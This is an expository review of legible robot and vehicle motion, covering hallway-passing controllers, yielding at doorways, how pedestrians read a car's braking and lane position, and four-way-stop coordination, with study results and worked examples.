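To use the generator, an engineer enters a goal and the desired label. A label of 0 marks the middle of the legibility ranking, although Shi and colleagues treat it as the most predictable movement. The direct path falls in the middle only if about half of the training paths are more legible than it is.

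At the highest setting, the generator performed about as well as Legibility Diffuser. In a three-dimensional simulation with a red target, it scored 3.88 on a measure of distance from the rival object, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model. Raising the label from −1 to 1 steadily improved the score from the observer model. However, the labels came from nearly the same score, so this improvement confirms that the network learned its labels but doesn't show that people would see a difference.

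An adjustable setting is useful because the need for legibility varies between scenes. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues adjust the style of movement automatically. They trained an ordinary diffusion model on 200 demonstrations, froze it, and then trained two small networks to steer it, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The result of their test for rivals inside an ellipse determines which network is active.

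The table shows their results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation measures how far the hand stays from the wrong block, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. The training demonstrations set the scales for both.

| | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
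| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Automatic switching | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser was less than half as efficient as the ordinary model even in clear scenes, where exaggeration could add little. With automatic switching, the arm took shorter paths than the ordinary model in clear scenes and stayed farther from the wrong block in ambiguous ones. The switching method was less expressive than Legibility Diffuser in ambiguous scenes, partly because it is unlikely to produce motion more legible than its demonstrations. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser and choose its settings, so the original might perform differently.

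They combined the two measures into a score that gives separation more weight when the blocks are close together and efficiency more weight when they are far apart. Their method did best on this score in clear scenes and came a close second in ambiguous ones. But the score favours switching between separation and efficiency, which the method was built to do, and separation is only a stand-in for legibility. No one has yet tested whether people would understand the movements sooner.

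The method also ran on a real arm. It took about 5 seconds to compute a movement, roughly the same as the ordinary diffusion model. Unless the robot can plan its next reach while finishing the last one, a person could lose more time waiting for the arm to start than they would save from a clearer path.

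## Which intention to show when people are moving too

Nearly all the methods described so far assume an observer who stands still and watches. In a hallway, the observer is walking towards the robot and has to get past it, so the right move for each depends on what the other does.

*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems that can arise when robots move among people. In the "reciprocal dance", the robot fails to predict where a person will step, and its movement surprises them. They react unpredictably, and the two briefly sway from side to side. In the "freezing robot problem", the software predicts each person's path separately, and the predictions become so uncertain that it can't find a safe way through. One remedy is to have the software account for people making room too.

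The definition of legibility that works at a table works poorly in a hallway, partly because the robot's destination is rarely in doubt. Suppose a robot sets off down the middle of a hallway 5.8 metres long, and the observer judges efficiency by distance in metres. After one metre, the formula from the worked example gives an 88% probability that the robot is going to the far end rather than staying at the near one. But the probability that it will pass on the left is still 50%, and a person coming the other way needs to know which side it will take.

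The definition also assumes that the true intent is fixed. A hand reaching for the green object has the same goal throughout the motion. In a hallway, the robot can use either side as long as the person takes the other, so its best intent can change when the person moves. A robot that clearly signals left is legible, but it will still block a person who has already chosen that side.

*Social Momentum* (2018) therefore proposed that robots communicate how they will avoid a collision instead of where they are going. The method uses people's past movements to estimate how they expect to pass, then moves the robot to reinforce those expectations. In simulations, its paths were less entangled than those from standard methods, and a user study suggested that observers find less entangled paths easier to read.

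### Five ways to walk down a hallway

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested these ideas with people walking past a real robot. They compared five controllers built on the same planning software. Twenty times a second, the software considers 250 possible movements over the next 3 seconds, assumes that the person will keep their current speed and direction, and scores each movement for safety and progress. The controllers differ in what they add to that score:

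- The destination controller treats the two ends of the hallway as the possible intents and rewards movements that make the robot's end more probable.
- The fixed-side controller has an imaginary goal on each side of the hallway's end and rewards steering towards one of them. The side is random and doesn't change during an encounter.
- The adaptive-side controller uses the same imaginary goals, but also applies the inference formula to the person's movement. It estimates which side the person is heading for and steers the robot to the other.
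- The Social Momentum controller rewards movements that strengthen whichever passing side is already emerging.
- The controller without legibility adds nothing.

Social Momentum uses the angular momentum of the robot and the person, which measures how strongly two moving bodies turn about each other, so it needs no imaginary goals. The angular momentum is zero if they are approaching along the same line. If their lines are offset, its sign depends on the side on which they will pass, and its magnitude grows with the offset. The software rewards increasing the magnitude without changing the sign, which can turn a small accidental offset into an obvious choice of side.

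The researchers tuned each controller separately, so the controllers differ in both which intent they express and how strongly they express it. Social Momentum moved the robot aside earliest and farthest, which may partly explain its success.

### The first hallway study

The study took place in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, with walls made of room dividers. The 45 participants came from university mailing lists and were 22 years old on average. They played factory inspectors who walked back and forth to put stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot always came the other way. Every participant encountered the robot under all five controllers, for about 80 seconds per controller, and filled in a questionnaire after each one.

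| Controller | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People rated the two adaptive controllers, Social Momentum and adaptive side, as significantly more competent than the other three. The differences among those three were not significant, so we can't conclude that showing the destination is worse than showing nothing. Discomfort ratings differed significantly only between the adaptive-side controller and the fixed-side and destination controllers.

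People's average acceleration is higher when they have to change speed or direction abruptly. It was significantly lower with all three passing-side methods than with the destination controller or the one without legibility. The amount of unnecessary turning did not differ significantly.

The destination controller probably did badly because its reward favours heading straight for the end of the hallway, so it discourages the robot from stepping aside. Participants complained that it "ignored my location".

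People walked more smoothly with the fixed-side controller than with the one without legibility, but they did not rate it as more competent. One participant said it "didn't adapt to my walking style". Clear signalling seems to have been enough to make people walk more smoothly, but their opinion of the robot improved only when it also responded to them.

Passing customs don't explain why people walked more smoothly with the fixed-side controller, because the robot and the person passed on the customary side in only 51% of those encounters. The figure was 81% with the destination controller and 76% with the controller without legibility, as neither signalled a side and people chose for themselves. Across all encounters, it was 69%.

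Participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell "where the robot wants to go", which was the study's direct question about legibility. Their ratings did not differ significantly between controllers, perhaps because the question was about the destination, which was obvious with every controller. But the study did not ask about the passing side, so it has no direct evidence that people inferred the robot's intent sooner. Its main measures were how smoothly people walked and what they thought of the robot. Both matter in a hallway, but a robot could also improve them by getting out of the way.

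### How early people settle on a side

To measure something closer to legibility, Goyal and colleagues analysed the recorded paths again. At each moment, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current velocity. They then found the moment from which this predicted distance stayed above 0.8 metres, and measured the time from then until the two were closest. A longer time means that the robot and the person settled earlier on how to pass each other.

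The researchers also calculated the robot's share of the avoidance, using a method from *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025). Conflict is 1 when two parties are heading straight for each other and 0 when they are due to miss. Each party is credited with the reduction in conflict caused by its own change of velocity. Suppose a robot and a person are heading straight for each other. The robot turns slightly, which reduces the conflict from 1 to 0.8, and then the person turns enough to remove the rest. The robot's share is 20% and the person's is 80%.

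| Controller | Time from settled passing to closest point | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

Encounters were settled about a second earlier with the passing-side methods than with the other two. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to people understanding the robot's intent and committing to a side sooner. But the predicted distance depends on both the robot's path and the person's, so it increases when the robot swerves early, even if the person hasn't noticed and keeps walking straight ahead. The times are therefore good evidence of earlier coordination, but only indirect evidence that people read the robot's intent.

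The results are harder to interpret because the robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding. Even the fixed-side controller, which didn't try to accommodate the person's choice, did 18% of the avoiding, compared with 14% without legibility. Separating the effect of signalling from that of the extra avoiding would require an experiment with robots that make equal room for people but differ in how early they show which side they will take.

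### Sharing the effort fairly

People did most of the avoiding, whichever controller the robot used. This is partly because the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, while participants in the first study walked at about 1.1, and a fast walker can change the predicted distance more easily than a slow robot can. In one of Probst and colleagues' simulations, a robot overtook a person walking at half its speed. Both used the same avoidance rules, but the robot did 64% of the avoiding and the person did 35%.

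The fairest share also depends on the situation. In the simulations, two equally responsive walkers who meet head-on each take 50%. If someone has to jump out of the way of a robot running up behind them, the person's share is 100%, which Probst and colleagues call completely unacceptable. If the robot goes around the person instead, its share is 100%, which is reasonable because the person couldn't see it coming.

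*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots, calls the expectation that people will yield to robots "robot privilege". On real pavements, pedestrians typically slow down or step aside while the robot keeps its course. One robot honked repeatedly at a man who was handing out leaflets and looking at his phone, but silently detoured around a barking dog.

Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, tried to make a robot clearer and fairer by changing an ordinary planner in two ways. One is a markup factor, which penalizes the same action more the later it comes in the plan. In their tests, the penalty rose by 5% for every tenth of a second, so it was about 3.4 times as large for a turn 2.5 seconds ahead as for the same turn now. The robot therefore turns early, and the person sees sooner which side it will take.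 Unlike the methods based on Bayes' rule, this one doesn't calculate what an observer believes.

They also gave the robot an inconvenience budget:

(cost of the planned path − cost of the ideal path) / cost of the ideal path ≤ 0.2

The ideal path is the one the robot would take if nobody else were there. With a budget of 0.2, avoiding people may raise the path's cost by at most 20% over that ideal. The path itself may grow by a different percentage, because the cost combines squared distances and squared changes in velocity. Like Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region, the budget limits extra cost, but it is meant to keep the robot from giving up too much of its own progress for others.

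Geldenbott and Leung compared their planner with several others in simulated head-on encounters. A robot using a common model of attraction and repulsion turned so late that the simulated person had to swerve sharply. A cautious robot froze, leaving the person to do nearly all the avoiding. A third planner made no allowance for cooperation, so the robot turned sharply and did more than its share of the avoiding. With the new planner, the robot and the person both moved aside and shared the effort more evenly, without coming closer than the 1-metre limit.

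These results come from simulated people who also minimised a cost function. Geldenbott and Leung let real people steer a simulated walker, but only to check that the planner was fast enough. They did not measure whether anyone understood the robot sooner.

### Distracted pedestrians

Pedestrians may be texting or talking when a robot approaches. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a number, λ, in the observer's inference:

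P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C_G / λ)

C_G is the cost of the observed movement if the robot's intent is G. λ is the inverse of the rationality coefficient β, so the same value can describe a distracted observer or one who doesn't expect the robot to be efficient. The larger λ is, the less the observer learns from a movement.

In the worked example of a reaching hand, raising λ from 1 to 5 lowers the true goal's probability from 0.61 to 0.52 on the straight path and from 0.76 to 0.56 on the bent one. With λ at 5, no position of the hand could raise that probability above 0.60. If the formula is right, exaggerating the motion has little effect on a very distracted observer.

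However, the formula assumes that an inattentive person sees everything the robot does less clearly. Someone who glances up from a phone may have missed the start of a movement completely but see the rest clearly. Holding or repeating the signal would help that person more than exaggerating it further.

The second study tested distraction. A new group of 45 people did the same sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only the two adaptive methods and the controller without legibility. Goyal and colleagues compared them with the first study's participants, who had not been distracted. The distracted group reported about twice the mental demand and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second compared with 1.11. About 91% of them answered every question correctly, so they were probably paying attention to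 the passage.

The researchers expected legible motion to help more when people were distracted, but they found no evidence that distraction changed its effect on any measure. Some benefits did survive:

| | Social Momentum | Adaptive side | No legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from settled passing to closest point, distracted | 2.35 s | 1.78 s | 0.81 s |
| Robot's share, distracted | 24% | 23% | 20% |
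| Acceleration compared with no legibility | Significantly lower | Lower, not significant | – |
| Ratings compared with no legibility | No significant difference | No significant difference | – |

Distracted people moved more smoothly around the Social Momentum robot without rating it any better. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may pick up simple motion cues at the edge of their attention without consciously working out the robot's intent. They may instead have responded to the extra space.

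The times are a reason for some caution, because they seem to depend on more than how well people read the robot. Even without legibility, encounters with distracted people were settled 0.81 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.28 seconds for attentive people. Distraction is unlikely to have made people better at reading the robot. The difference may partly come from the robot's own reaction, since it accelerated more sharply around distracted people.

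Among distracted participants, Social Momentum's advantage in acceleration over the controller without legibility was larger for faster walkers, rising from 0.12 to 0.25 metres per second squared between the slower and faster quarters of the speed range. But the combined influence of speed and distraction on this advantage was not statistically significant. The robot always moved at the same speed, which the researchers think was slow enough for people to concentrate on the audio without fearing a collision. A faster robot would give people less time to notice a signal and make missing one more dangerous. Participants in both groups were young, came mostly from one university and met one robot at a time, so the results may not hold for older pedestrians or crowds.

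### Yielding at doorways

When a doorway has room for only one party at a time, the useful intention to show is who will go first. If a robot yields by stopping, people may not be able to tell whether it is waiting, broken or about to move. *Back-off* (2021) describes a clearer movement in which the robot backs away from the bottleneck. This makes the robot's own trip less efficient, but people can infer that it is yielding because a robot about to go through would have little reason to back away.

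In a video study with 167 people, backing off was the most legible of four movements. In a follow-up experiment, 78 people met a real robot that either stopped and waited or backed off by a short or long distance. In the second encounter, people got past more efficiently when the robot backed off a short way than when it stopped. By the third, every version delayed them only slightly. Backing off may therefore help most where a robot keeps meeting new people, such as in a hospital lobby, and less in an office where everyone knows it.

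The setting can also affect what people expect a yielding robot to do. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) had 56 people escape from a virtual hotel down a narrow corridor containing four robots. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4, people gave robots that pulled aside an average rank of 1.29, compared with 2.25 for robots that moved along the wall, 2.91 for those that froze and 3.55 for those that took the shortest path down the middle. When the walls had niches, people felt calmer if the robots used them. They felt more delayed when robots moved along the wall past empty niches, even though their own path was clear. People may find such a robot easy to read but not understand why it isn't using the space. The participants were all under 35, and the emergency was simulated in a game.

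A robot can also be legible without yielding. In *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction*, Vaughan and Thomas (2019) designed a more assertive and communicative robot so that people would recognise when it had the right of way.

Whether yielding or going first works better may change as people get to know the robot. *AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) simulated a person who met the same robot at a doorway 15 times and became less cautious, then aggressive. When the robot predicted the person's movements with a fixed model, the two came within half a metre, which counted as a collision, in seven of the encounters. The researchers' software instead keeps updating its estimate of how the person expects both the robot and themselves to behave, including each one's speed and how much distance each will keep.

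## Showing a pedestrian that a car will give way

A pedestrian at the kerb judges whether an approaching car will give way mainly from how it moves. Participants in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) rated a driverless car's yielding behaviour and speed as more important to their crossing decisions than any explicit signal. The way a car brakes can make it obvious early that it will stop, or keep the pedestrian waiting until it is stationary.

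### The gap first, then the braking

Pedestrians seem to decide in two stages. They first judge the time gap, which is how long the car would take to reach the crossing point at its current speed. If the gap is long enough, they cross without waiting to see whether the car slows down. Otherwise, they look for signs that the car is yielding.

Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues observed both stages in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (2023). Thirty people stood beside a virtual one-lane road, projected onto the walls and floor of a room, and walked across when they chose to. A driverless car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h with a time gap of 3 or 6 seconds. It braked from the start, braked later and harder, or kept its speed.

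With a 6-second gap, many people crossed almost at once, before they could see much braking. They did so in 118 of 180 trials when the car braked from the start, 108 when it braked late and 105 when it didn't brake, but these differences were not significant. When the car braked, people who didn't cross at first mostly crossed once it had stopped or was about to stop. With a 3-second gap, hardly anyone crossed in front of a car that kept its speed, but everyone eventually crossed if it braked.

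*Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019), which used real and simulated traffic, found that pedestrians leave themselves less time to cross when cars are faster, apparently because they overestimate how long a fast car will take to arrive. It also found that pedestrians seem to take a growing time gap as a signal that it is safe to cross.

### How quickly the gap changes

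If d is the car's distance from the crossing point and v is its speed, the time gap τ is d/v. Its rate of change is

−a·d/v² − 1

where a is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. At a steady speed the rate is −1, because the gap shrinks by one second every second. Braking raises the rate, and above 0 the gap is growing.

At a rate of −0.5, the car is braking at a constant force just strong enough to stop it at the crossing point. At any higher rate, it is braking hard enough to stop before that point. Pedestrians can judge this without knowing the car's speed or distance, because they can estimate the time gap by dividing the size of the car's image in their eye by how fast that image is growing.

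With constant braking, the rate at the start depends only on how much of the available distance the car needs to stop. It is −0.5 if the car needs all of it and 0 if it needs half. A driver who starts braking farther away can therefore produce the same rate by braking more gently.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) is 30 metres from the crossing, a time gap of 3 seconds. Braking at about 1.7 m/s² stops it at the crossing point. Braking at 3 m/s² stops it about 13 metres short, and at 4 m/s² about 17 metres short.

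Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, use two curves to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to cross at a given moment:

probability from the gap = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2(τ − 5)))

probability from the braking = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7(rate − 0.5)))

On the first curve, half of pedestrians accept a gap of 5 seconds. On the second, half accept a gap that is growing by half a second every second. The model takes a weighted average of the two curves, 63% for the gap and 37% for the braking. In the model, the pedestrian makes a new decision every second.

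| Braking | Rate at the start | Probability from the braking alone | Probability with the 3-second gap included | Probability of crossing by the third decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1.7 m/s² | −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 m/s² | −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 m/s² | +0.2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | more than 0.99 |

The last column covers decisions at the start, after one second and after two, and assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately. Harder braking makes only a modest difference at first, but the difference grows quickly. After two seconds, the car braking at 4 m/s² has slowed to 2 m/s and is still 18 metres away, so in the model the pedestrian is almost certain to cross. For the car that will stop at the crossing point, the rate stays at −0.5 while the gap keeps shrinking, so the pedestrian has little reason to step out before the car stops.

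These curves are rough. They imply that about 15% of pedestrians would step in front of a car that doesn't brake, but hardly anyone did so in Tian and colleagues' simulator with the same 3-second gap.

### What the clearer signal costs

Braking at 4 m/s² subjects passengers to about 2.4 times the force of braking at 1.7 m/s², and it gives the driver behind less time to react. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that cautious but unnecessary stops might cause rear-end collisions. A car that stops 17 metres short also needs about 4 seconds to cover that distance from a standstill if it accelerates at 2 m/s².

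The car can make up the time it loses by braking hard if the pedestrian starts sooner. Suppose the pedestrian takes 2.7 seconds to cross the lane. If the car brakes hard, the pedestrian steps out after 2 seconds, but if it brakes gently, the pedestrian waits for it to stop completely. The hard-braking car reaches the crossing after about 8.9 seconds, moving at more than 8 m/s. The gently braking car stops at the crossing after 6 seconds and has to wait there until 8.7 seconds, then pull away from a standstill. The hard-braking car ends up about 2 seconds ahead, and the pedestrian gets across 4 seconds earlier.

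If the pedestrian is looking at a phone or doesn't want to cross, braking harder gains nothing. Pedestrians may also learn to take advantage of cars that always give way.

### A planner that weighs the signal against its cost

Amann and colleagues built their two curves into software that decides whether a car should yield and how clearly it should show this:

1. The software lists positions the car could reach and times at which it could reach them. The positions are 1 metre apart and the times 0.2 seconds apart, up to 10 seconds ahead. For a crossing 30 metres away, this gives 1,500 combinations.
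2. For each combination, it calculates the smoothest motion that gets the car there on time. It does this by penalising jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, and changes in the jerk itself. It discards any motion the car couldn't perform.
3. It plans the rest of the drive to the crossing point, balancing smoothness against time.
4. It predicts the pedestrian's response to the whole motion by combining the probabilities from each decision.
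5. It chooses the motion with the lowest joint cost. This cost covers the car's jerk and progress, as well as the pedestrian's expected progress and waiting time.

Because the plan has two parts, the car can slow down sharply at first and then speed up again without having to stop.

Unlike the legibility methods for robot arms, the planner predicts only whether the pedestrian will cross, not what they believe about the car's intent. Pedestrians who cross usually believe the car will give way, but they may also cross because the gap has become long enough.

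In simulations, a car started at 10 m/s from three distances. At 40 metres, the planner made the car yield with a strong signal, slowing it enough for the time gap to grow. At 90 metres, the planner predicted that the pedestrian would accept the initial 9-second gap without any signal, so the car sped up slightly.

At 30 metres, as in the worked example, the planner kept the car at a constant speed. It predicted that the pedestrian would see the car wasn't stopping and would cross after it had passed, about 3 seconds later. The planner also considered plans that signalled yielding strongly, but they disadvantaged the car more than they helped the pedestrian. The plan with the worst score braked hard but only briefly, which was uncomfortable for the passengers and still didn't persuade the pedestrian to cross. Braking just hard enough to stop at the crossing point wouldn't have scored best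 either, because the pedestrian would have taken too long to be convinced.

The distance at which the car begins to yield depends on the weights that Amann and colleagues gave to comfort, progress and waiting. The joint cost also has no term for traffic law, so at a crossing where pedestrians have priority, the car would need a separate rule to make it yield even when driving on has the lower cost.

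Amann and colleagues tested the software's plans on the same simulated pedestrian it had planned for, so the results don't show that real people would respond as predicted. They based the curves on studies of real pedestrians, but they call their results preliminary and intend to test the software in real encounters. Their model also treats each decision as the pedestrian's first and doesn't allow for differences between individuals.

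### Early braking and late braking

In Tian and colleagues' experiment, cars that braked from the start slowed at 0.6 to 2.7 m/s², and cars that braked late slowed at 1.6 to 5.7 m/s². All stopped 2.5 metres from the participant. Among people who hadn't crossed at once, more crossed before the car stopped if it had braked early. If it had braked late, they tended to wait until it stopped.

The same people later watched short clips of these approaches and said whether the car was stopping for them or passing. They recognised yielding more readily when the car had braked early, even when the time gap was changing at a similar rate. So people use more than the rate to judge, and the planner may give too little weight to early braking. The experiment can't separate the effect of late braking from that of hard braking, because the late-braking cars always braked harder.

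In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) compared three ways of stopping from 50 km/h. Twenty-three people in their twenties watched videos of a real car and swiped up or down on a tablet as they became more or less willing to cross. Gentle, early braking kept their willingness highest as the car came near, while aggressive braking made them more anxious. Even a second after the aggressively braking car had stopped, they were less willing to cross than in front of the gentle one.

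In the third approach, the car slowed early but then stayed relatively fast before braking hard. Participants said the early braking suggested it would yield, but its later speed made them doubt this. During the last three seconds before it stopped, they were significantly less willing to cross than with gentle braking. Early braking may therefore lose its value as a signal if the car doesn't keep slowing. The planner could create the same doubt if it slows a car sharply and then lets it speed up before the pedestrian has started to cross.

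The cars in both experiments followed a fixed script. In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that the driver and pedestrian in each of 32 pairs could react to each other. They told both to imagine being late for an important meeting. In 1,279 encounters, most drivers either yielded clearly or kept going.

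Pedestrians tended to cross first when the driver braked early and softly or late and hard. When the driver braked late and softly, the car often went first. This is consistent with the experiment by Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, in which people also crossed in front of cars that braked late and hard, but tended to wait longer before crossing. Drivers were also responding to pedestrians, so some may have braked softly because the pedestrian was already hanging back.

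Early, gentle braking can also be hard to see. *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* (Sripada, 2020) reviews experiments in which people detected braking more quickly when it was late and hard, although pedestrians feel more comfortable when drivers brake early. A car approaching from far away at high speed may have to brake more firmly than comfort requires for pedestrians to notice the braking.

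Some pedestrians may need a clearer signal than others. In *Crossing in the dark*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2026) had 29 people aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 cross a virtual road by day and by night. The yielding cars began to brake 30 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres from the participant's path. At the start of braking, the time a car would take to arrive at its current speed was therefore falling by about 0.45 seconds per second. Among people who waited for the braking to become obvious, the older group waited longer. Both groups were generally more cautious at night.

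### Stopping short

Drivers sometimes stop well before a crossing, and *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) treats this as a signal. According to the research it summarises, this exaggerated braking makes the driver's intent clearer and makes pedestrians more confident that they can cross safely. Sripada describes similar observations of real traffic, in which people felt comfortable crossing when drivers braked early, slowed considerably and stopped well short.

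Stopping short might also help for a simpler reason. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian by trial and error. It sees cars imprecisely, reconsiders its movement every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to change it. Its training rewards balanced safety against progress, waiting and effort.

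Like people, the simulated pedestrian learned to start crossing earlier when a yielding car approached more slowly and stopped farther away. It estimates the car's position, speed and acceleration, but does not separately estimate the driver's intention. Some of the benefit of stopping farther away may therefore come from the extra room rather than from showing that the car will yield. The same uncertainty arose in the hallway experiments, where the robots that signalled which side they would take also did more of the work of avoiding a collision.

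### Slow cars

People seem to interpret a car's movement as more than a changing distance. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues (2019) had 22 people respond to a car approaching in 15 different ways. In the two approaches designed to show yielding, the car slowed from 20 to 3 km/h within 3 seconds and then kept rolling. Most people recognised that it was slowing down, and they trusted it more than they trusted cars that behaved oddly.

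One of the odd cars crept along at 0.8 km/h. Whenever the participant looked at it or came near the kerb, it sped up to 3 km/h and then slowed again. Some participants thought it was trying to scare them, while others thought the driver had only just noticed them and was now braking. Another car set off at 1 km/h and sped up to 15 km/h. It surprised twice as many people as cars that slowed to 15 km/h or drove at that speed throughout, and several people said its slow start had confused them.

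Driving very slowly can therefore make it harder to see that a car intends to yield. Crosato and colleagues' review of earlier research also found that a yielding car could be harder to understand when it approached very slowly.

Pedestrians can also mistake a slow car for one that is giving way. In the first clips of a car travelling at a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90% of Tian and colleagues' participants thought it was giving way when the time gap was 6 seconds, and 65% did when it was 3 seconds. They got better at recognising that it wasn't slowing down as they saw more of the approach. Hardly anyone crossed with the 3-second gap, so a mistaken judgment didn't necessarily lead to a dangerous decision.

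This is still a problem for the planner, which treats a steady speed and a short time gap as a clear sign that a car isn't yielding. Its curves use only the time gap and the rate of change, so they give the same prediction for a slow car as for a fast one. A slow driverless car that isn't going to yield may need to make that clearer than the planner calculates.

### Moving sideways in the lane

A car can also change its position in the lane to signal that it will yield, without braking any harder. Sripada tested this online with videos of an automated car that approached at 40 km/h. In the yielding videos, it began to brake 30 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres from the viewer. In most videos it also moved sideways by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres. The analysis covered 638 people, who held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross.

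For some participants, the car moved towards them when it was going to yield and away when it wasn't, while for others the directions were reversed. When the car yielded, a sideways movement in either direction made people significantly more willing to cross. The effect lasted about two seconds of the video when the car moved towards them and about one second when it moved away. When the car was going to drive on, moving sideways made no significant difference.

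The size of the shift mattered only for participants who knew that the car would use its position as a signal. When moving towards them meant yielding, a shift of 1.2 metres made them more willing to cross than a shift of 0.4 metres, but when moving away meant yielding, the smaller shift worked better. This suggests that moving towards the pedestrian is the more natural signal, even though people can learn the opposite one.

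A larger experiment supports this. In *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021) showed each of 1,104 people 28 videos twice. According to the *Supplementary data for the paper Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (2021), it worked better for the car to move towards the pedestrian when yielding and away when driving on than to do the reverse.

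The principle of rational action could explain this. A driver who is going to pass a pedestrian has a reason to leave more room, while one who is going to stop doesn't. The drivers in Yang and colleagues' experiment did the same without being told to, drifting slightly away from the pedestrian when they kept going and towards the pedestrian when they yielded.

Moving towards someone is a riskier signal than braking early. If the car then fails to stop, it will pass closer to a pedestrian who has just become more willing to step out.

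## Four-way stops: yielding, inching forward and reversing

A pedestrian at the kerb mainly has to work out whether the car will stop. At a four-way stop, both cars have to stop, and either could go next. Each driver's best choice depends on what the other does, which game theorists call a coordination problem.

### The junction as a game

Suppose cars A and B stop at about the same time and neither driver is sure whose turn it is. Each can go or wait. These invented numbers show how each outcome turns out for A and B, in that order:

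| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| A waits | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

In the two good outcomes, one car goes and the other waits. But the drivers are in identical positions, so they have no way to know which outcome to aim for. If they behave alike, the only stable solution is for each to go with a probability p that makes going and waiting equally good. On average, going is worth −10p and waiting is worth −p − 2(1 − p), or p − 2. These are equal when p is 2/11, about 18%.

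Both cars then wait about 67% of the time, exactly one goes 30% of the time, and both go 3% of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is about −1.8. If they keep trying with the same odds, it takes three rounds on average for anyone to move, and when someone does move, both cars go at once one time in ten.

Suppose A yields clearly, perhaps by stopping early and well back from the line, and loses an extra 0.3 by doing so. If B always understands, A gets −1.3 and B gets 0. Both do better than −1.8, even though A goes second and bears the loss from signaling. If B waits whenever the signal isn't clear, A gets −2.3 in those cases, so yielding clearly is still better for A if B understands it more than about 48% of the time.

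However, each driver would rather go first, and if both yield they get −2.3 each. If both know a rule for who goes first, one waits and gets −1, the other goes and gets 0, and neither has to give up any payoff to signal. Extra signalling is therefore most useful where the rule leaves some doubt, as in a near tie.

With the same numbers, politeness can be inefficient. If A clearly has priority but lets B through, and B understands, the two get a total of −1.3, compared with −1 if A had gone. Giving way out of turn makes sense only if B has more to lose by waiting, or if A can't use its turn because the road beyond the junction is full.

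### Yielding in turn and out of turn

A slowing car may be yielding, but how people interpret it depends on whether they think it should yield. Kitazaki and Myhre, in *Effects of Non-Verbal Communication Cues on Decisions and Confidence of Drivers*, showed 65 drivers animations of two cars due to arrive at the same time at a junction without signs or signals. The other car kept its speed, sped up or slowed down, and sometimes the experimenter demonstrated a hand gesture its driver was making.

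Participants rated from 1 to 5 how often they would yield in that situation and how confident they were about the other driver's intention. The table shows what changed when the other car slowed down instead of keeping its speed.

| Situation | Other car slows | Other car slows and its driver waves |
|---|---|---|
| Participant has priority because the other car is turning left | Yield less often, more confident | Yield less often, more confident |
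| Other car has priority because the participant is turning left | Yield as often, less confident | Yield less often, less confident |
| Both cars are going straight | Yield less often, no more confident | Yield less often, more confident |

When the other car was yielding in turn, slowing down was enough and the driver's wave added nothing. When it was yielding out of turn, slowing down only made people less sure what the driver intended. The wave made them yield less often, but they were still less confident than if the car had kept its speed. A driverless car that offers its turn therefore needs a clearer cue than slowing down.

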